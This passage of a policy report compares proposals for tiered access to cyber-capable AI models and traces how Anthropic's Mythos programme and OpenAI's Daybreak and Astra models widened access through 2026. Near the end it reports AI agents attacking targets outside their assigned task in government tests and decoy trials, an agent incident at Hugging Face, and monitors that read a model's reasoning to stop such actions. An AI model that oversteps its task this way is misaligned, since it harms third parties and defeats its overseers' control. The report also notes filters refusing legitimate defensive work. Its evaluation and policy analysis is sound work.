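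The two proposals would differ more once free models had caught up. Under the IAPS design, a developer might then switch to Promote Access, since its restrictions would mostly inconvenience defenders. Under MAIAM, the result depends on what "frontier" means. If it means the best systems of the day, last year's model could drop out of Tier 3 as newer ones overtake it, but if it means a fixed level of dangerous ability, the model would stay. Toh and Jain describe Tier 3 as "at or near the frontier" but also rely on capability thresholds, and they do not say whether the thresholds would move.

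### Gatekeeping and large firms

Choosing which users get access also gives some of them a commercial advantage, which is the central concern of an essay that four Comcast employees wrote for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. They argue that when a developer admits some firms in an industry and keeps its reasons private, the others have to guess whether the cause was risk, relevance or personal connections. Customers may then prefer the firms that got in. A single developer's choices will also leave security gaps, because no developer knows all the equipment that communications networks, power companies and factories run on. Comcast has an interest here because it operates communications infrastructure of the kind its employees want considered, but that does not weaken the argument about gaps.

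The essay's model is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling a company about a flaw and giving it time to make repairs. Before this practice spread, companies often treated security researchers as attackers, and news of flaws took companies by surprise. From the late 1980s, emergency response teams developed common procedures, which later became international standards. The authors want a similar public framework for early access to AI, and they set five questions it should answer:

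- Who is eligible?
- What do participants have to do in return?
- How does access spread from the first users to later ones?
- Who convenes and coordinates the participants?
- Who defines the rules, including the penalties for misuse?

Aspen Digital sketches answers to some of these questions. It proposes that eligibility depend on how much damage an organisation's disruption would cause, or on how well placed its technology is to produce useful findings, and that the application process be public. Participants would have to handle the model securely and share what they learn. Aspen Digital sees no need for a new licensing system, because existing American bodies, such as the councils that coordinate each infrastructure sector, could do the convening. Public criteria would make favouritism easier to challenge, but a framework that answered all five questions openly could still favour large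 firms, because the failure of a large operator usually does the most damage.

Ee and co-authors foresaw much of this. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that poorly designed tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and might invite legal action. To address arbitrary gatekeeping, it advises developers to explain how they choose users, and suggests that a third party could run admissions when an applicant competes with the developer. Its main reply to the concern about large firms is that the first places should go to organisations whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security providers. That is a good answer for a school that buys protection from an admitted provider, but it doesn't help a rival provider that the developer turned away. Ee and co-authors leave the antitrust question to others because it is outside their expertise, but they caution that any legal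 protection for cooperating firms should not unduly favour incumbents.

They also concede that security researchers have long valued openness, since unaffiliated outsiders often make important discoveries. Their scheme for vetted independent researchers partly addresses this concern. It could cover tens of thousands of people, who would each verify their identity and accept closer logging. That is less open than the field is used to, and some defenders will refuse monitoring that might expose confidential client information.

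Toh and Jain respond to the charge of gatekeeping by having independent evaluators and national safety institutes decide who gets access. They admit that restricting frontier systems concentrates power, and expect a broad Tier 2 to reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Kembery and Reed leave the decision to the company but want it to define terms such as "trusted third parties" precisely and publish a summary of its policy. Outsiders could then notice when it broke its own rules. Kembery and Reed also warn that if a company adopts such a policy but applies it badly, the policy might weaken the demand for legislation while leaving access as poorly governed as before.

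### When access would widen

None of the four designs sets a date for moving a capability to a wider tier or includes an expiry rule. Kembery and Reed come closest to requiring exit conditions. They ask companies to commit in advance to when they will "roll forward" or "roll back" access for a group, and to list in the full report on each decision the circumstances that would change it. If the company published this list, an outsider could use it to check a promise of wider access. But the company writes the conditions and judges whether it has met them. They also say the company should not widen access without a clear safety case, so the restriction continues if nobody finishes one.

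In the IAPS design, the developer can also delay wider access. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that more defenders could gain access "over time" as organisations repair existing flaws and the security field matures, but it sets no test for when this should happen. It recommends regular checkpoints for reviewing access, and an internal body that could narrow access after a warning sign. As an example, it suggests that developers might agree on a 90-day window in which major software makers could search their own systems with a new tool. The window would work as an expiry rule if general release had to follow on day 91, but the report does not say what happens when it closes. A user's admission, by contrast, can lapse by itself, because a developer might grant access only until a defender has finished a particular task, or require the defender to requalify regularly.

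Under MAIAM, a regulator may provisionally place a system one tier higher because its developer has not yet demonstrated its safety. This is the only placement with an exit condition, and the system moves down when the developer supplies the evidence. Either party can therefore delay the move, the developer by failing to provide evidence and the regulator by rejecting it. Safety evidence cannot lower a system that is in Tier 3 because of its capability, since the highest-rated axis determines the tier.

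The Aspen Digital essay proposes expanding access in phases, so that the first participants can sort their findings and begin repairs before others get the capability. It does not specify how much repair is enough or who would decide. Slow repairs by the first participants could therefore delay access for everyone else, and some of those participants would profit from the delay. A deadline would limit this problem. The IAPS report describes a 90-day window, with vulnerability disclosure as a possible model, and the Aspen Digital essay is based on the same practice.

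A restriction meant only to give defenders a head start loses most of its purpose once attackers can get the capability elsewhere, so a developer could set it to end after a few months unless someone showed a reason to renew it. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that models with public weights trail the best ones by about eight months, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. None of these authors proposes such an end date, and their estimates are too rough to set one for any particular capability.

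A search of the arXiv preprint server for papers since June 2025 found no proposal to apply expiry rules or trade-style lists to AI access. The search did not cover news reports or the rest of the web, so one may exist elsewhere. The closest result was *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns a treaty limit on computing power rather than the admission of users. The paper includes conditions for relaxing the limit and a clause that lets a state withdraw, but it proposes dropping that clause if no state outside the treaty has a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

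They include relaxation conditions because computing power is a stand-in for danger, and they think a restriction that captured the danger accurately, perhaps by naming specific capabilities, might not need them. Access lists already name capabilities, so on this view they could do without such conditions. In *Asymmetry by Design*, however, Ee and co-authors treat a model's capability as itself a stand-in for risk, because the harm also depends on how well defenders have prepared. A model that finds a certain kind of flaw is less dangerous once software makers have fixed most flaws of that kind, although its capability score stays the same. By this reasoning, a list based on capability scores would need a separate condition for lifting its restrictions.

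## Anthropic's Mythos models: named partners first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, making public release conditional on better safeguards without setting a date. By December, Anthropic had released the model's successors to the public in a heavily filtered form and to vetted security workers in a less filtered one. The least filtered form remained limited to a small group of organisations.

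### What Mythos Preview could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at attacking software to its general strength in coding and reasoning. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the model for a few weeks and found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, the model found several flaws and chained them into an attack that turned an ordinary user's access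 into complete control of the machine.

The Linux result is the most worrying of the three, because an attacker usually needs a working sequence of steps rather than a single flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute tests this ability with two cyber ranges, which are simulations of multistep attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges from start to finish. A simulation cannot establish how the model would do against a real network whose staff were watching for intruders.

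The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic's evidence suggests otherwise. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Opus 4.6. But Anthropic conceded in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, and claimed that Mythos was better only at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them.

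A later result suggests that both sides are partly right. In November Help Net Security reported, citing Anthropic, that an unnamed security firm said one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. At least one other model had therefore found each of the rest. If that is typical, other models could find many of the same bugs, and the case for withholding Mythos rests on the hardest flaws and on its ability to turn them into attacks.

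### The terms of Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing's partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own foundational systems and in open-source software. Permitted work included testing compiled programs without their source code and staging attacks on their own networks. Anthropic's usage credits would cover substantial use during the preview, after which participants would pay for the model. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

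The partners had only a light duty to report, which was to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose, and it published its first report after 45 days. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects.

Anthropic's statements about wider access grew more definite over two months. On 7 April Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that its "eventual goal" was to let users safely deploy "Mythos-class models at scale" for cybersecurity and other purposes. To do that, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to refine those safeguards first on an Opus model that posed less risk.

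On 22 May Anthropic said it looked forward to a general release "in the near future", once it had developed "far stronger safeguards". On 2 June it said it was working as quickly as it could to make "Mythos-level capabilities" generally available, but that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had strong enough safeguards. It also planned to give many more organisations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks through its vetting scheme, the Cyber Verification Program.

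Anthropic stated this exit condition in advance, but outsiders could not check whether it had been met, because Anthropic never said what share of attacks the safeguards had to stop or who besides itself would judge them.

### How many organisations got in

By 22 May Anthropic counted about 50 partners. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. A week later Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) put the expanded programme at more than 200 companies and governments. Anthropic then opened new routes to access. Its help pages list who may apply but not how many were admitted.

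| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Launch partners and other maintainers of critical software | 11 outside partners and over 40 others |
| 2 June | The same, plus organisations in power, water, healthcare and other sectors | about 200 |
| 21 August | Claude Enterprise customers, through a code scanner only | not stated |
| 6 October | Security teams and individuals who pass vetting | not stated |

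### One model in two forms

On 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public, seven days after saying that the necessary safeguards did not exist. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the model came in two forms: Fable 5 has conservative safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and is for a small group of partners.

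Anthropic may have finished its safeguards within the week, or it may have been nearly done and chosen not to say so in advance. Observers had little warning. CyberScoop's report on the June expansion had said that Anthropic would not release Mythos-class models to the public because it lacked sufficient safeguards.

Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the filters on Fable 5 were deliberately conservative, so they would also send some legitimate security work to another model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that three days after the launch, a White House directive barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone. Anthropic later restored them.

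Versions 5.1 and 5.2 kept the split. Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests, a slightly larger drop than for requests overall. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's launch price.

By October, Mythos was no longer Anthropic's strongest model for attacking software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists results on CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out multistage cyber operations. Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. Any customer could therefore buy access to a more skilled model than the restricted one, but Anthropic's filters blocked the use of that skill. Anthropic was now restricting who could have the filters removed, rather than who could use a particular model.

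### The Cyber Verification Program as a middle tier

The Cyber Verification Program did not offer access to Mythos until October. In July Anthropic described the program as a free one for professionals whose legitimate work was interrupted by the filters, and limited it to Opus and Sonnet models. On 21 August the company promised to loosen the filters for members "in the coming weeks" and to give them Mythos-class access after that. It did both on 6 October, when it merged the program with Project Glasswing.

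Each of the three levels described earlier now includes Mythos. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the level with the fewest blocks, and did not need new approval for the models they already used.

Anthropic tested how far the levels differ by running Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench with the filters set for each one. The test had ten challenges with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gave the results:

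| Access | Trials blocked, out of 50 | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The Red Team result is almost the same as the model's score with no safeguards, so the safeguards barely limit a vetted testing firm on these tasks. A Defense member's result is much closer to the public's. Anthropic would want to block these tasks at that level because they are attacks. Four still succeeded, so its filters do not block every attack. The test provides little evidence of how often Defense members can finish legitimate work, which matters more to them. Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet refusals and blocks on permitted tasks.

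The company also widened access without giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger arises when someone can steer a model directly, and that a criminal could do far less with only a suggested patch or a security alert. Since August, Claude Enterprise customers have been able to scan code they own with a Mythos model through a product called Claude Security, even without joining the vetting programme. The model returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person has to approve each fix.

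Other companies may sell similar products built on Mythos if Anthropic approves them. Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications in October, but by early December it was doing so for defensive products whose customers could neither direct the model nor see its raw output. The process is slow and bureaucratic, but it does widen access, which could now reach organisations with no security staff of their own.

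### What defenders found and fixed

Finding flaws was the easy part. By 22 May Anthropic had run Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 as high or critical. Independent security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved the high rating. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overstated the severity in about three cases out of ten.

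By then, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic said the number was low because the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. A few had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason no longer explains the later counts. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck examined the ledger in which Anthropic tracks these reports and found 202 fixed flaws and 2,096 that Anthropic had reported but could not confirm as fixed. Less than a tenth of all findings had reached a maintainer. By November, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity had counted only 217 fixes, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

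That figure cannot be the total for Glasswing, because Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in one version of Firefox. Partners mostly repair their own code, so they don't have to wait for a volunteer to do it. In October Anthropic said that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own scanning of open-source code had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these flaws were high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* added that over 9,300 patches had come out so far, which is about 7% of the flaws if each patch fixes one.

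These larger numbers are less reliable than the ledger. They come from a survey of some partners, which produced 33 reports, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) noted that organisations had classified their findings differently. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but a voluntary survey is a weak basis for that estimate, since the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to respond.

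Schneier objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But that doesn't justify withholding the totals of flaws each partner found and fixed, which would have made the head start much easier to evaluate. Anthropic concedes in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that the project has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

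### Who was left out

The eleven outside launch partners were all American, and most were very large companies. They included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and could use the model for months while competitors outside the programme could not. Axios called the AI companies "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

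In its defence, Anthropic says it chose partners by how many people depend on their code. For most of the organisations added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Like the similar argument in *Asymmetry by Design*, this does little for rival security vendors that were left out. The October rules help those rivals somewhat. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year and can show certified testers and a sample of recent work. But to use Claude for its clients, it needs a second approval for each service.

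Ee and Kraprayoon complained that access alone does little for operators of power grids and hospitals. Anthropic first responded in June by giving operators and their suppliers access. On 8 October it added a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which sends engineers to the site along with the models. This is close to what Ee and Kraprayoon had asked for, except that Anthropic, rather than a government-backed programme, decides who needs help first.

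Some foreign governments were among the organisations admitted by June, but the US government now takes part in reviewing every new applicant for Specialized Access. Anthropic also considers whether an applicant's legal environment could force it to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An allied country's cyber agency could be rejected for the last reason alone. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. It gives no criteria or timetable, so a government that depends on American software cannot tell whether or when it will be able to test its own networks with the same tools.

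### Did Fable keep the promise?

Anthropic kept its April promise as worded when it released Fable 5. It had said that it would not release Mythos Preview, but that a model of the same class would follow once safeguards could block the most dangerous outputs. It never released Mythos Preview, and two months after the promise it released Fable 5 with such safeguards. Programmers and physicists could then use a model of that class for ordinary work.

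In April, Anthropic had named cybersecurity first among the purposes for which users would deploy these models, and in June it spoke of putting Mythos-level capabilities into general access. The general release did not give security workers those capabilities in their own field. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models, including Fable 5.1, "block most cyber work". Milder tasks remained open to everyone, but the capability that had caused the restriction, finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, stayed restricted.

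In August, Anthropic wrote that its goal had "always been" to expand Mythos-level defence to as many defenders as it safely could. This is narrower than the aim it described in April, which involved users deploying the models themselves. The code scanner meets the August goal.

The less restricted model reached a wider tier through the Cyber Verification Program rather than Fable. It moved from restricted to sensitive access in October, six months after the launch and roughly when Anthropic had said it would. This is the clearest case of access to Mythos models widening as promised, because the June offer of Mythos-class access for many more organisations was specific enough to check. But the widening was incomplete, since most new members get stricter filters than the original partners have.

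Anthropic has not committed to going further. In June 2026, it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. If they release these models without strong safeguards, the defenders' head start will end. Anthropic has set no date or test for lifting the restriction at that point, and it can "review, narrow, or withdraw" a vetted user's access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

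## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic gave Mythos to named partners first and opened it to vetted applicants six months later, whereas OpenAI began with vetting. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened in February 2026 and admitted individual security workers after an identity check. By November it had become part of a larger programme, Daybreak, which OpenAI says has thousands of security professionals taking part. But OpenAI still chose which organisations could use its strongest cyber model, and it had not yet kept its September promise to let ordinary defenders use more of GPT-6 Astra's security capabilities.

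### From a pilot to Daybreak

The pilot started on 5 February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work alone for hours or days. Individuals who verified their identity would meet fewer blocks on security work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Teams that needed a more permissive model could only express interest in an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI also committed $10 million in free usage to teams with a record of fixing open-source software and critical infrastructure. It expected other companies to offer models with similar skills soon, some with public weights, and wanted defenders to have OpenAI's models first.

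On 14 April OpenAI added more levels to Trusted Access for Cyber and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, a common task in malware analysis. OpenAI gave it first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Companies applied through an OpenAI account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026).

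GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May. OpenAI then had three levels of access: the ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. Asked for a working exploit, the ordinary model refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner that checks whether a site runs an affected version. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tools for that attack and tested them on a local copy. OpenAI had mainly trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

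By June these models were part of Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists the other parts, including a tool that finds and patches flaws in a customer's code and a project to repair open-source software. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that a partner programme also let approved security companies build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into products for their customers. This matters for small organisations, because a company with ordinary Daybreak access may use it only for internal work.

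In August, OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for advanced security testing, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red. Many defenders had complained that all the leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

It is hard to measure the programme's growth, because OpenAI's announcements give few numbers:

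| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI added | Users it reported |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Identity checks for individuals, invitations for some teams | not stated |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | an aim of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| 16 April | First list of participants | 17 named companies |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | "a smaller set of partners" |
| 10 August | Daybreak Blue and Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber | not stated |
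| 1 September | Full cyber access to Astra | a small, unnamed group |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | "thousands" in Daybreak as a whole |

The April figures were the size OpenAI was building towards, not the number of people it had admitted. The November figure comes from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which does not divide it between Blue and Red. The programme has probably admitted far more people than Mythos did in its first months, but outsiders cannot tell how many have more than the lowest level of vetted access.

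### How a user gets in, and what OpenAI watches

Under the rules in force in November, individuals could apply only for Daybreak Blue. They had to be adults with a paid account. They first had to turn on a stricter form of account security, which disabled passwords and email codes and required a physical key, a small device that proves the owner is present. They then had to verify their identity and register the key for Daybreak. Completing every step did not guarantee admission. Organisations applied separately and could be asked to describe their security work, their intended tasks and the account they would use.

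Daybreak is off by default, even for successful applicants. An administrator has to enable it for particular employees or projects, and the user then turns it on for individual requests. All other requests go through the ordinary safeguards. This reduces the damage an intruder or a careless colleague could do with an approved account, and lets OpenAI see which requests the customer regards as security work. GPT-6 Cyber has tighter controls, and developers can send it requests only from internet addresses that the organisation has registered.

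In May OpenAI said it would still block vetted users from stealing credentials, deploying malicious software or attacking other people's systems. Members also accept monitoring and sign a statement about how they will use the models. OpenAI tightened the entry rules over time and applied them to existing members, so individuals who had not added a physical key by 1 October lost access.

### Objective checks and chosen partners

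When OpenAI expanded the programme in April, it wanted to use "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, and planned to automate the decisions over time. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) adds that the company did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This position seemed aimed at schemes like Project Glasswing, which had begun a week before the expansion.

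Two days later OpenAI published its first list of participants. Of the 17 companies, eight were banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, and most of the others were large technology or security companies. JPMorgan Chase, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also launch partners of Glasswing. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names only two bodies that had GPT-5.4-Cyber, the American and British government institutes that test AI models, which received it for evaluation. It does not specify which of the companies had the model.

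Government agencies also joined. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, a Ukrainian ministry, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Poland's emergency response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and the company has released fixes.

OpenAI can fairly answer that naming well-known participants does not prevent anyone else from applying. Its published criteria are a bigger problem for the principle because, besides identity, risk and intended use, they include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Applicants can prove their identity, but they cannot know in advance how OpenAI will judge their usefulness to the rest of the field. OpenAI also tells customers that buying its products does not guarantee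 admission, which protects the programme from favouring the biggest spenders but leaves the decision with OpenAI.

The gap between principle and practice is wider in the higher tiers. Blue comes closest to sensitive access, since most of its requirements for individuals are public and the same for everyone. Red requires a separate approval. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red, and only some had access as an exception. *Asymmetry by Design* had predicted that independent researchers would be among the first to lose access after a jump in capability. A freelance researcher who needs to prove a flaw with a working exploit now has to join or form a business that OpenAI will approve.

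OpenAI is funding efforts to reach organisations that might not apply on their own. On 3 September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help for defenders of essential services, under *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The programme's main page, *Daybreak*, offers $1 billion in credits through an application page for collective cyber defence. This appears to be the same commitment. If so, part of the sum pays for use of OpenAI's own models, which probably costs the company less than the figure suggests.

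### Astra reaches the Critical level

In April, OpenAI expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for the next, more powerful models, and thought it would need more extensive defences only "over the long term". Less than four months later, on 7 August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did when working as an agent.

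On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in the process.

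The tests led by human experts were closer to real attacks. Astra built a complete attack on a well-protected browser, in which opening a single file let the attacker run commands on the user's computer. In an operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI ran and judged all these tests itself, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the results, because the rating delayed its product.

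To guard against criminal use, OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against the model breaking into systems without being asked, OpenAI added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised. OpenAI admitted that these protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

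### Who got the full capability

OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Initially, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use the model for advanced security work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies from the trusted access programme that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. OpenAI thus restricted access while disclosing less than Anthropic, which had published the launch partners for the scheme OpenAI implicitly criticised in April.

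OpenAI presented it as a first step, "with access through Daybreak Blue expanding afterward to support defensive use", but set no date for the expansion. Fortune reported that it would come once OpenAI was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". Outsiders cannot check whether that condition has been met, because OpenAI did not say how many harmful requests Astra must refuse or how many legitimate ones it must allow.

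By 21 November, more than eleven weeks later, OpenAI had not extended reduced refusals to Blue, the tier it had named for expansion. Blue customers could use Astra only with the same safeguards as the public, and OpenAI said it was "working on" reducing refusals for them. Red organisations had Astra with reduced refusals. The alpha group was probably only part of Red, in which case access had widened within Red.

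A Blue version apparently already existed in some form, since OpenAI said in its September announcement that the test scores it published for Astra "reflect capabilities with Daybreak Blue access". The delay therefore probably had more to do with risk than with building the product.

In September, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that a pre-release Astra had sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it without OpenAI's cyber filters. Blue access to GPT-5.6 Sol in August had removed filters of this kind, so the test came close to what Blue customers would have received. The finding also complicates OpenAI's own evidence from a test with decoy targets, modelled on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In that test,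 GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. A model can stay within bounds in one test and fail to in another, so a cautious company might reasonably want more evidence before giving such a model to thousands of users.

OpenAI also has a financial reason to widen access, because it sees cyber defence sales as an important source of revenue, according to Fortune. That makes it less likely that the company delayed out of indifference.

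### GPT-6 Cyber takes the top place

On 5 November, before Blue customers had fuller access to Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a stronger specialist model that also has a Critical rating. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 42.4% for Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI also trained it to stay within its assigned task, and it strayed in under 1% of trials, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

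In OpenAI's demonstration on the Linux kernel, a system built around GPT-6 Cyber flagged 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. For 948 of these, it produced exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The computing cost about $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices, or roughly $1,300 per exploitable flaw, so an attacker with the same access could afford to find many.

Accounts of the repairs conflict. The Vanguard USA, relaying CyberScoop, reported that all the flaws had been patched. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026) reported that OpenAI had sent Linux's maintainers several hundred reports with fixes and would send the rest in stages. The second account is more plausible, given how slowly volunteer maintainers worked through Anthropic's findings.

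On 21 November, 16 days after the release, an organisation in the Red tier still needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI had therefore not yet extended access to the whole tier, but it was too soon to say that it had broken its promise.

### Widening or refilling

There are two ways to read this record. OpenAI's own account is that each tier widens as safeguards improve. In May it expected access "to broaden over time" as its checks on users and its monitoring got better. The alternative is that the restricted tier never empties, because each new model refills it while older capabilities pass down to everyone else. OpenAI's list of 21 November helps to compare them:

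| Model | Ordinary customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | All organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

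Access has widened in several ways. OpenAI has admitted more people since February, and Blue members get fewer refusals on four general models, some of them far stronger than anything available when the pilot began. Anyone can also now buy Astra for ordinary work.

But new models seem to keep refilling the top of the list. OpenAI released specialist cyber models in April, May, August and November, and each took the most restricted place. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* technical documentation defines a standing label for the company's "most advanced" cyber models. The label at one point pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber and can be redirected to a successor. The general models show the same pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra joined the list with reduced refusals for Red only, before the original Astra had reached Blue.

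Contrary to the refilling account, older capabilities pass down only in part. Astra, which is on general sale, beat the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitGym, so the skill has passed down, but permission to use it for attacks mostly has not. OpenAI has not released its old specialist models to a wider tier. GPT-5.4-Cyber is missing from the November list, and OpenAI will retire GPT-5.5-Cyber without having offered it to Blue. In the August refusal test described earlier, nearly all advanced attack requests still went unanswered under Blue access.

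The tasks OpenAI recommends for the middle tier have barely changed either. In May OpenAI listed reviewing code, sorting reported flaws, analysing malware, building ways to detect attacks and checking patches. In November it kept these five and added incident response. A Blue member in November could therefore do much the same work as in May, but with a better model. Exploit development and authorised attacks remained in Red.

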